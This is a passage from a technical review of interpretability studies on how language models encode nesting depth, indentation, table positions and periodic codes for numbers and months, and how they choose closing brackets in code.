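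The first component explained about 47% to 54% of the variance among the indentation centroids. With six levels, a separate direction for each would give five equal components of 20%, and a straight line would give one component of 100%, so the representation lies between the two. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the extra dimensions come from code structure. For example, lines at level 0 tend to be imports and definitions, while deeper lines are more often loop bodies and return statements. Continuation lines probably add to the spread, because a line inside an unclosed bracket is usually indented without belonging to a deeper block.

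Sparse features seemed to cover indentation less evenly than depth. Among the top 20 features, 7 or 8 were selective for indentation, compared with as many as 15 for depth in Gemma-2-2B, and the indentation features mostly responded to level 0. But a feature counts as selective only if its peak activation is more than three times its mean, which is harder to achieve when there are fewer values. For example, a feature with full activation at one value and half at each neighbour has a peak 5.5 times its mean over 11 depths, but exactly three times its mean over six indentation levels, so it would fail the test for indentation.

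The models differ most in how much their heads twist the indentation centroids. Qwen3-4B's highest score is 0.803, and the Gemma models' are 0.214 and 0.331. Bassi and Tomar describe Qwen's twisting of indentation and number magnitude as 4 to 10 times stronger, but the scores they report give ratios of 2.4 to 3.8. The Qwen heads that twisted indentation most kept the levels roughly in order, with ordinality scores of at least 0.77, whereas the heads that twisted magnitude most scored at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar interpret the indentation heads as doing what the boundary heads in Haiku do.

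The evidence does not fully support that comparison. With only six levels, a random order scores 0.77 or higher about one time in ten, so one head with such a score is weak evidence, though several are harder to dismiss. The scores also leave out the keys. Gurnee and colleagues needed the keys to work out what the boundary heads compare, so it is unclear what the Qwen heads would match an indentation level against.

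Something other than counting may also be inflating the twist scores. In Qwen3-4B the first component's share jumps to nearly 100% in the middle layers for indentation and table rows, and it reaches 95% even for order of magnitude. A change this similar across quantities may have little to do with any of them. Many large language models have a few residual channels with values far larger than the rest. If such a channel differs between centroids, it dominates both the principal components and the distances, and a head that ignores it gets a high twist score without rearranging the count. This would fit Bassi and Tomar's observation that twisting is stronger across Qwen's heads in general, not just in a few specialized heads. They suggest instead that Qwen's position encoding or attention design is responsible. Rescaling every channel to the same variance before computing the scores would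 help separate these explanations.

### Table rows and columns

A Markdown table marks every cell boundary with the same vertical bar, so a model has to count bars since the last line break to know the column, and count line breaks to know the row. The probes were most accurate around the middle of each network, which suggests that a token's identity does not supply the column, although Bassi and Tomar say it supplies both column and bracket depth. They could still be right about columns if their synthetic tables gave each column its own kind of content, because the cell text would then reveal the column.

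The column probes were almost perfect, and more than 90% of the variance among the column centroids lay along one axis. The row probes were only 75% to 82% accurate, and the row centroids needed one to four components, with Qwen3-4B at the low end and the Gemma models at three or four. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the scoring, since there are 15 rows and only nine columns, and mistaking row 11 for row 12 counts as a full error.

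Claude 3.5 Haiku also tracks both row and column numbers. Gurnee and colleagues built 20 small Markdown tables and found two families of sparse features. Row features are active on the bar that opens a particular row, and column features on the bars of a particular column. A model needs this information to predict a cell's contents, since one column may hold text and another numbers. On larger tables, they trained a probe for each row and column number. The similarities between the probes' weight vectors showed ringing, and the vectors traced the baseball-seam curve that also appears in the particle simulation.

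Haiku's table positions lie on a rippled curve, while columns in the Gemma and Qwen models lie close to a line. Much of this contrast may come from the methods, since Gurnee and colleagues plotted probe weights, and Bassi and Tomar plotted centroids. For character counts in Haiku, six components captured 95% of the variance among centroids but only 82% among probe weights, probably because a probe must emphasize whatever distinguishes neighbouring values. A 90% variance threshold can also hide a bend, as it would for the hand-designed arc code for depth. Comparing different counts within one model is more informative. In Gemma-2-9B, Sinii and Balagansky needed about three components for character counts, while one is enough for columns. The representation of a count up to 150 is more likely to bend than that of a count up to 8.

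Neither team altered the encoding of a table position inside a model to see whether the output changed. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) compared 16 models and reports that early layers take in the whole table, middle layers pick out the cells relevant to a question, and late layers amplify them. This matches where the column and row probes work best, but it concerns which cells the models use, not how they encode the cells' positions.

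### What the patching test shows

Bassi and Tomar tested the main directions for each quantity by activation patching. They replaced a token's coordinates along the three leading principal components of the centroids with those of a token that had a different label, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. They then used the probe to predict the label again. The table gives the probe's accuracy before and after patching, at the layer where the drop was largest.

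| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 50% → 15% | 46% → 19% | 46% → 5% |
| Indentation | 93% → 43% | 95% → 28% | 90% → 38% |
| Table row | 72% → 14% | 82% → 13% | 74% → 11% |
| Table column | 92% → 18% | 94% → 11% | 86% → 21% |

Replacing three random directions changed these scores by at most one percentage point. The drops show that the probes get most of their information from three of the more than 2,000 directions, except for indentation. There, the probes still labelled 28% to 43% of tokens correctly, so they must also use information outside those three directions.

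Bassi and Tomar say that patching these directions lowered R² more than 28 times as much as patching random ones in every case, but for order of magnitude in Qwen3-4B the ratio was about seven (22.2 against 3.10). R² has no lower limit, so a drop of 22 means the predictions became very inaccurate. The Gemma-2-9B probe for magnitude had an R² of −2.92 even before patching.

Random directions are a weak control, since three of them contain only about a thousandth of a typical vector. A stronger control would replace the three directions along which all tokens vary most, whatever their label. The researchers also conclude that the subspace is "necessary for linear decodability", but showing this would require training a new probe on the patched vectors. When Jiang refitted depth probes after deleting a direction, the probes almost always recovered.

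Even a complete version of this test would not measure the model's behaviour, because it scores the probe. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this and list a test of the model's output as future work. A depth version could follow the aluminum experiment in Haiku by replacing the vector for depth 3 with the one for depth 2 at the end of `print(max([a, b, c` and checking whether the model closes one bracket fewer. The choice of layer would also matter. In a Pythia-410M that Jiang fine-tuned to output depth, the probe was most accurate at layer 22, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 9.

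### Depth in what models write

Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, gave CodeLlama-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, 168 unfinished lines such as `print(str(str(12`. A comment above each line described what it should print, so the only sensible continuation was one token containing all the missing brackets. The model was always right when two or four brackets were missing, but only 76% of the time when three were. Every failure had 9 to 11 opening brackets, most of them already closed. Since the current depth was only 3, the errors seem to come from the number of earlier brackets. A stack that discards closed brackets wouldn't make these errors, but a noisy running count of openers minus closers might.

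Miller and colleagues found that the correct token became the model's top choice at layer 25 of 32 when two closing brackets were missing, and only in the last layers when three or four were. Two late heads attend mainly to the innermost unclosed call. One promotes the right number of closing brackets, and the other always promotes two. Attending to one token could be enough to find the depth, because the innermost open bracket has the same depth as the current position. If an earlier layer had stored the depth at that bracket, the head could copy it, but they didn't test whether this happens.

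*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) extended the task to seven models, from GPT-2 to models with about 7 billion parameters. All seven closed one or two brackets without error, but most did poorly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% on four. The reliable head in CodeLlama, on its own, ranked the four possible tokens correctly almost every time, while the whole model was right 96% of the time.

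They also found an MLP neuron in layer 19 whose activation averaged −1.04 when one bracket was missing and 1.29 when four were. Negative values promote `)`, and positive values promote both `)))` and `))))`. The neuron's sign therefore separates shallow from deep nesting, but the neuron can't distinguish 3 from 4 very well, and the model needs other components for that. This resembles the threshold in the sparse Python model, which only had to distinguish a flat list from a nested one.

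Outside code, *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looked for depth in models that solve puzzles about trees. The prompt contained a drawing of a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes, and the model had to write the shortest path from one node to another. Because the numbering changed each time, a probe couldn't infer depth from a token's identity, which removes the main weakness of the bracket probes. In the largest model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a linear probe recovered the depth of each node in the answer best at layers 25 to 35, and it did better on puzzles the model solved correctly.

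The probe was trained only on trees with at most two levels below the root (depths 0, 1 and 2). On trees with three or four levels, its predictions correlated with true depth at only about 0.2 to 0.3. A second probe, which predicted the number of steps between two nodes, transferred much better. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can work out distance from the nodes involved, whereas depth needs a stable reference to the root. With only three depths in training, the depth probe may also have learned something specific to small trees, such as whether a node is a leaf.

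They then deleted the probes' directions while the model wrote its answers, and accuracy fell about as much as when they deleted the same number of leading principal components of its reasoning text. Unlike Bassi and Tomar's patching, this tests the effect on the model's output. But five of the six deleted directions came from the distance probe and only one from the depth probe, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to depth. Probes fitted on 50 principal components instead of 10 were considerably more accurate, but deleting their directions changed the model's output much less.

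## Periodic codes for numbers, months and token position

Months, weekdays and the last digits of numbers repeat in a way that bracket depth doesn't, and language models store all three at least partly as angles. A periodic code places the value v at the angle 2πv/T on a circle,

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T)),

so values that differ by T share a point. To add two numbers, one adds their angles. With T = 10, the number 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The sum is 432°, the same direction as 72°, which is the angle of 2. The circle gives the last digit of 12 and loses the ten.

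Circles with other periods can supply what is missing:

| Period T | Angle of 7 | Angle of 5 | Angle of the sum | Numbers from 0 to 99 at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, … |
| 100 | 25.2° | 18° | 43.2° | 12 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the network could read it exactly, but its neighbouring values are only 3.6° apart. If the reading is off by up to two, the answer could be anything from 10 to 14, and the circle with period 10 then narrows it to 12.

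Adding the angles takes more than adding the vectors. The vector sum of the points at 252° and 180° points to 216°, halfway between them. A network needs products of the coordinates, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and attention and MLPs can both approximate products.

### Early evidence, 2023 and 2024

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of a periodic code for numbers, in a one-layer transformer trained only to compute a + b modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of all possible pairs. It memorized those pairs early on and learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Its embeddings stored each number as sines and cosines at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, and the later parts of the network used five of these (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Attention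 and the MLP combined the sines and cosines into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), and the output layer gave each candidate answer c a score close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies.

Each of these waves peaks at the right answer. With one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With five equally weighted frequencies, the best wrong answer averages about 0.52. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Other networks solve the task with different numbers of frequencies, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a change in training settings can produce a different mechanism. A recurrent network can also learn such a code, according to *Low Rank and Sparse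 Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025).

Modular addition is cyclic, so a circle is a natural way to represent its numbers. Ordinary addition isn't cyclic, but Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found periodic patterns there too, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy, and examined how each layer's output changed the scores of the possible answers. Those changes rose and fell across the number range with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as well as much longer ones. The researchers then filtered out either the long-period components or those with periods of about 10 or less.

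| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors are consistent with these separate roles. Without the slow waves in the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without the fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

The periodic features came from pretraining. GPT-2-XL trained on addition from scratch did not develop them. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54.0% when trained from scratch, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model.

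Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups that placed the days of the week and the months in order around a circle. The researchers then tested models on questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 answered 10 and 8, about what guessing would give, so having the circular features was not enough to do the arithmetic.

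To test whether the two larger models used the circles, Engels and colleagues moved the day or month to another point on its circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from a question about the new day or month. They also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday, and suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

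### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the residual stream vector for a number a as a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. This function describes a helix that turns at four different rates as a increases. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively.

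The researchers tested the formula with a patching experiment. They ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the one the formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 8.34 with the right number's real vector, 7.21 with the helix, 6.83 with the circles alone, 6.13 with the first nine principal components, and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. Adding the line to the circles therefore helps little with addition. For division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the vectors must hold something else that these tasks use.

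In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert this helix into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines. They suggest that models use circles because a single direction is too noisy, and preliminary results indicate that GPT-J would add much less accurately if it used only its linear direction.

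The circle with period 100 is the least certain part of the formula. Any smooth code for 0 to 99 contains a slow wave of about that length, and the researchers chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. Smoothness can't explain the fast waves, but the statistics of text might. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, in older word vectors, and even in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

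A peak also doesn't show that the code is usable. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and fitted a classifier to read each number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM scored at chance even though its peak at period 10 was larger. In the LSTM, the average embeddings for the ten digits were far apart, but individual numbers were scattered so widely around them that the groups overlapped. Depth centroids have the same problem, since they can form a neat curve even when individual tokens do not.

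The classifier's accuracy also depends on the training data. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, the peaks remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

### Month sums in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converting 14 to February. On a circle with period 10, the angles for 6 and 8 are 216° and 288°, which add to 504°, or 144°, the angle for 4. On a circle with period 20, they are 108° and 144°, which add to 252°, the angle for 14. The addition does not use a period of 12, although a model that stores months on a circle could find the answer by turning the circle by half.

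The researchers located the step by searching for small subspaces of the residual stream where swapping vectors between two questions changes the answer predictably. For example, moving the month from a question about October into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token, swaps of the starting month worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, they mostly failed, and swaps of the answer began to work. The results were similar for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

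They then swapped vectors between tasks. The vector from `6+8=` made the model answer February to a month question. Vectors from month questions made the model complete an addition problem with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. It never completed one with a month. Vectors from month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both questions is March. A circle for the answer month appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

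This is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the token that names the day or month. Their result shows that the model reads the month from there, but not that it computes the answer by rotating that circle.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, do most of the adding. Deleting them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each of which handles one period and writes to its own pair of directions. Two of the neurons handle period 2, and deleting only these moved probability from the right month to its neighbours, much as expected from the table for 7 + 5.

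Feucht and colleagues also steered the answers with probes trained only on plain addition, by moving the circles to the angles of a different sum. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests the circles alone don't fully control the later layers.

Todd and colleagues, who ran the character count helix experiment described above, used this account to train the same model. Their 1,074 questions had offsets of up to 95 months and sums of up to 96. Llama correctly answered every question with a sum of 12 or less, but only 36.3% overall. They again trained one adapter on the answers and another only on the geometry, both with sums of up to 24. The geometric loss applied to eight planes at layer 18, one for each combination of a period T (2, 5, 10 or 20) with either the starting month or the offset. In each plane, it pulled the average vector for each value v toward the angle 2πv/T.

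| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on month questions |
|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.9% |
| Training on the geometry only | 73.3% |
| Original, with the sharpened planes patched in | 37.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning had sharpened the same circles without being designed to. The fit of the base-10 periods to ideal circles (R²) rose by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. But the last row shows that the sharper circles do not themselves improve the answers. Todd and colleagues recovered most of the gain only when they patched in the 16 directions along which the trained and original models differed most.

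One possible reason is that the original model often fails after the addition. Feucht and colleagues found the correct sum in the model's vectors for 63% of the month questions it got wrong. For those questions, clearer inputs to the addition would not help. Either way, the experiment is stronger evidence that base-10 circles are a useful training target than that they are the cause of the model's errors.

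### Between the points on a circle

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between weekdays are meaningful on a circle drawn through the seven weekdays' average vectors, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the weekday's vector around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured how fast the vectors in later layers and the output changed. Both changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between, so the response resembled a staircase with seven steps. The earlier *Manifold Steering* study found smooth changes, but it moved the vector at layer 28, close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response.

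They then repeated the time-of-day test. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3° along the circle, whereas neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as clock times did. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large shift outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to store the time of day mostly outside the weekday circle.

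Sentences that left the day uncertain didn't fill the gaps either. In examples such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors stayed near one of the two days and moved toward the centre as the odds became more even. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't fully understand what causes regions of low sensitivity, and that the scores for the weekday names account for part of the staircase. Weekdays are also separate categories, and nesting depth likewise takes only whole-number values, so a smooth curve through its averages would not by itself give a meaning to the point between depths 2 and 3.

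### Token position

GPT-2 encodes token order with a table of 1,024 learned vectors, one for each position, and adds the matching vector to each token's embedding. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), Yedidia plotted these vectors along their three leading principal components and found that they wind around an axis. Yedidia left open why training produces this shape. Gibson (2025) adds that the vectors have nearly constant length after the first 100 positions, which would limit how much layer normalization distorts them.

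Most newer models use rotary position encoding, which builds the circles in. *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) describes the contrast with GPT-2: instead of adding a vector for each position, the model rotates pairs of dimensions by an angle proportional to the position. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) gives the standard definition, which divides the d dimensions of the queries and keys into d/2 planes and rotates the plane with index i by

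θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d)

radians per token. The periods run from about 6 tokens in the fastest plane to nearly 63,000 in the slowest. If a query at position m and a key at position n start at an angle φ to each other in one plane, that plane contributes

|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θᵢ)

to the attention score. The positions enter only through their difference. A head can therefore prefer the token three places back wherever it is in the text, without learning a rotation as the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku have to for character counts.

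This doesn't give the nesting depth, since an opener can be any number of tokens before its closer. It also seems to remove the absolute position t, which a network needs to recover the depth if it averages the brackets.

Rotary models nonetheless represent the absolute position t. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this to two sources. First, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the softmax divides by a sum with t terms. Hayakawa and Sato's three-layer bracket network gets its position in the same way. The second source is the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its vector therefore develops in the same way whatever follows, and later heads use it as a fixed reference. Replacing the start token's embedding removed 40% of this second contribution for tokens near the beginning.

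Image models, which divide a picture into patches, also need a reference point. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that in models with rotary encoding, probes at an early layer identified a patch's row or column 95% to 100% of the time at the picture's edge, where a patch has neighbours on just one side, but only 14% to 56% of the time in the centre. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the edge.

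### Would a circle suit depth?

A depth code has to support steps of one and a comparison with zero, and a single circle makes both awkward. As the five-value circle in the first section showed, a full circle puts the deepest value next to zero, so noise could turn the maximum depth, say ten open brackets, into none, whereas on a line it would only turn a depth into a neighbouring one. A longer period would separate the two ends, but the depths would then lie on an open arc, like the one Yao and colleagues designed.

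A recurrent network whose update can rotate its state can easily count in steps of one, because an opener can move the state one place forward around a circle and a closer can move it back. An attention head adds up values and cannot rotate a state this way. Adding suits a running total on a line, which the network would then have to convert to angles.

Nesting depth also lacks the properties that give rise to circular representations of numbers. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit numbers because people write them in decimal digits and favour some numbers over others. The text never states its nesting depth, so there is no particular reason for a period of 10. Periodic structure could appear if the model were asked to report the depth as a number, since the answer would then be a numeral.

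A short-period code could still be useful alongside a linear one. The neuron that Rai and colleagues found for closing brackets didn't separate 3 from 4 very well. A signal for whether depth is even or odd would help separate them, as the period-2 neurons do for sums.

None of the depth studies, from Tiwari and colleagues to Bassi and Tomar, tested for a periodic code, so they don't rule one out. Bassi and Tomar's centroids are evidence against a large circle. Eleven evenly spaced points on a circle would have half their variance along each of two principal components, but these centroids vary mostly along one. The remaining variance could still include a small, fast wave. The count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a precedent for a closed circle either, because Gurnee and colleagues found an open curve whose ripples come from the waves that also cause ringing.

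A simple test would be to fit a classifier to predict from single tokens whether the depth is even or odd, since a peak in the averages can mislead, as it did with the LSTM's numbers. The test text would have to include tokens other than brackets, because a classifier could otherwise get the answer from the token's position.

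## How models read nested code

Dyck strings and most prompts that researchers write for larger models leave out much of what makes brackets difficult in real programs. Real code has brackets that don't mark nesting, tokens that contain several brackets, and a second kind of nesting shown by indentation. Deep nesting is also rare, so models see few examples of it.

### What code adds to bracket strings

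In `print(":(")`, the second `(` is part of a string and opens nothing. An exact count of nesting depth therefore requires tracking whether the current token is inside a string or a comment. This is awkward because a quotation mark, unlike a bracket, looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, so its effect depends on the marks before it.

*LatentMD* (2026) compares the two kinds of delimiter in text that models write. Nine models produced JSON, a data format built from nested braces, at one or two levels, three or four, and five or more. Every output parsed. The models then wrote Python docstrings, which start and end with three quotation marks, and had to include the same three marks inside the text. The code parsed 97.8% of the time for small models, 56.7% for medium ones, and 31.7% for large commercial ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed every time because the inner marks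 ended the docstring early. Both models are now old, but the contrast suggests that ambiguous delimiters cause more errors than a few levels of braces.

Tokenization also complicates bracket matching, because a single token can hold up to four closing brackets. According to Rai and colleagues, a model that outputs `))` first when the line needs `)))` rarely gets the line right.

Python also nests blocks of code by indentation:

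```
for row in grid:
    for cell in row:
        total += cell
print(total)
```

The last line ends two blocks without any closing symbol. Indentation shows each line's level, but Python ignores line breaks and indentation while a bracket is open, so interpreting the spaces at the start of a line requires knowing whether the bracket depth is 0. Separating depth 0 from all other depths is therefore useful for a model that reads Python, and Bassi and Tomar found the centroids arranged this way in Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

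### A depth probe on Python functions

For the code experiment, Jiang cut Python functions from the public CodeSearchNet collection into 256-token chunks and labeled each token with the bracket count at its last visible character. A token containing `)))` therefore received the count after all three brackets. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M to output this count, then fitted a linear probe at every layer.

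Jiang attributes the probes' high accuracy at the input layer (85.9% for Pythia and 81.6% for Mamba) to most of the labels being shallow. Some counting may also have contributed. Elsewhere in the study, Jiang reads the vectors after each layer has run, and if the input-layer probes did the same, the first layer could already have combined information from several brackets.

Only 7 of the 16 possible counts occurred, and a larger sample did not contain the others, so the results cannot show how accurately these models represent depth in general, such as whether they separate depth 8 from depth 9. The labels also include brackets in strings and comments, so the probe would score lower on a model that correctly ignored those brackets.

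Comparing layers within a model is less sensitive to the skew. Pythia neared its best accuracy 55% of the way through its layers, and Mamba 83% of the way through. Pythia was also earlier on bracket strings. But Jiang had trained both models to output the count, so the experiment can't show that ordinary pretraining produces a depth code. Jiang also did not delete or replace anything on the Python task.

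A smaller check avoids the first problem. Jiang probed Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, without further training, on bracket strings written in each model's own tokens. The table shows the best layer for each quantity.

| Quantity | Accuracy of guessing evenly | Pythia-1.4B | Mamba-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 9% | 73% (layer 3 of 24) | 76% (layer 24 of 49) |
| Stack top | 50% | 86% (layer 7 of 24) | 84% (layer 27 of 49) |

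In both models, depth is most readable a few layers before the stack top is. A network that uses depth to find the matching opener would need to compute them in that order. The evidence that these models work this way is thin, because it comes from two random seeds and the layer where a probe reads a quantity best is often not the layer where the model uses it.

Older probes of code models, such as AST-Probe, were designed to recover a program's whole syntax tree from the hidden vectors. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) instead examines how well syntax can be read from the vectors at different layers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, syntax was hardest to read at layer 36 and became easier to read in later layers. Layer 36 falls within layers 31 to 43, where the vectors seem to represent what a program does and largely leave out details such as variable names. The suggested explanation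 is that the model first converts code into a form that doesn't depend on the programming language, and later turns it back into valid syntax.

Bassi and Tomar's results look different, with indentation most readable around the middle of Gemma 2 and Qwen3. The two findings may be compatible, because a single token gives the indentation level but no token gives the shape of a syntax tree. Alternatively, the models may differ.

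### Two routes to the right closing bracket

A network could choose a closing bracket by keeping a depth value and writing that many closers. Or it could attend to the matching opener and copy its type. The routes usually agree, but they differ on this code:

```
left = "("
total = max(values
```

One bracket is open, so the right closer is `)`. Suppose the network counts every bracket character, including the one in the string.

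| Text so far | Brackets really open | Plain count |
|---|---|---|
| `left = "("` | 0 | 1 |
| `total = max(` | 1 | 2 |
| `total = max(values` | 1 | 2 |

At `values`, the depth route reads a count of 2 and writes `))`. The matching route finds the latest opener whose count equals the current one, which is the bracket after `max`, and writes `)`. This comparison still works because the stray bracket raised both counts by one. Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model made the same kind of error as the depth route when a comment containing `[` misled it.

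The matching route also makes errors. After the network writes `)`, the count is 1 and the latest opener at that level is the one inside the string, so the network could add another `)`. A stray bracket inside the call causes a worse error. In `max("[", values`, the latest opener at the current level is the `[` in the string, so the network would write `]` instead of `)`. Both routes need to recognize strings to be fully reliable.

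CodeLlama-7B shows signs of both matching and counting. Two of its late heads attend to the innermost unclosed call, as matching requires, but its errors track the number of brackets on the line. It failed on some lines that needed three closing brackets and on none that needed four, but Miller and colleagues point out that the lines needing four never had more than eight opening brackets, while every line it failed on had at least nine. The heads may find the right opening bracket but copy from it a number that earlier layers computed by counting.

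The larger study by Rai and colleagues suggests that no single mechanism determines the answer. They checked which components, on their own, ranked the right number of closers first at least 70% of the time. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 did so for just one of the four possible numbers, 6 for two, and one for all four. None of its 131,072 MLP neurons did so for more than two numbers, and neither did any head in Llama 2 7B or Pythia-6.9B.

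For some models, multiplying the outputs of the most reliable components by a factor between 1.1 and 2 raised accuracy on the bracket task from 0% to around 100% without reducing scores on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. This shows that these models already contained a usable signal for the number of closing brackets, but less reliable components had outweighed it.

However, each test line had the form `print(str(str(123`, with no brackets already closed and none inside strings, so counting the opening brackets was enough. A component that passes this test might still fail on the example above.

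The small number of reliable heads could also partly reflect the 70% threshold. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) found that a cutoff similarly affected their search for the components that make code models prefer Python to other languages. When the search could keep 12 components, it found a circuit that beat random sets of the same size in 1 of 15 settings. When it could keep 40, it found one in 6 of 15.

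### Beyond the depths seen in training

A model that counts correctly up to depth 5 may fail at depth 6. To separate depth from length, *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) trained small GPT-2-style transformers to evaluate nested expressions. The expressions use postfix notation, in which an operator follows its inputs and brackets are unnecessary. For example, `01*1+` means (0 AND 1) OR 1, which is 1. It has two operators, and its depth is 2 because the second operator needs the result of the first.

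One model trained on Boolean expressions with at most five operators. The table shows its accuracy on others, where guessing gives 50%.

| Depth | 5 operators | 7 operators | 10 operators | 13 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 57% | 62% | 56% |
| 6 | – | 54% | 54% | 58% |
| 7 | – | 48% | 51% | 52% |

Among expressions of equal length, accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth, while its correlation with length among expressions of equal depth was only −0.21. The second figure understates the effect of length. At depth 4, accuracy falls by 30 points between five and seven operators and then levels off, a pattern that a correlation over the whole range mostly hides.

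In the main experiment, models were trained on 9,000 expressions nested up to 5 levels deep and tested on expressions up to 12 levels deep. Their accuracy was close to zero by depth 8 on three-digit arithmetic and 51.8% at depth 12 on Boolean expressions. A second method repeatedly used one network to find the innermost expressions that were ready to evaluate and another to replace them with their values. It scored 66.7% at depth 12 on the Boolean task.

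He's explanation is that each transformer layer can resolve only one level of nesting. In a six-layer model, the right answer did appear at later layers for deeper expressions, and adding an operator without adding depth did not delay it. But models with four and eight layers lost accuracy at the same rate, staying within one point of each other up to depth 10. If the number of layers were the limit, the eight-layer models should have stayed accurate at greater depths. The training data seems a likelier cause, since a method that fails beyond five levels would fit it just as well. The task is also harder than keeping a depth count, because the network has to compute a value at every level. Yao and colleagues' hand-built network only tracks depth, which takes two layers whatever the bound.

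Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, trained a recurrent network on 10,000 bracket strings from Dyck-(30, 5), each at most 40 tokens long. The network carries its state from token to token and updates it five times per token with the same weights. At every position, it was trained to predict the closing bracket that matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

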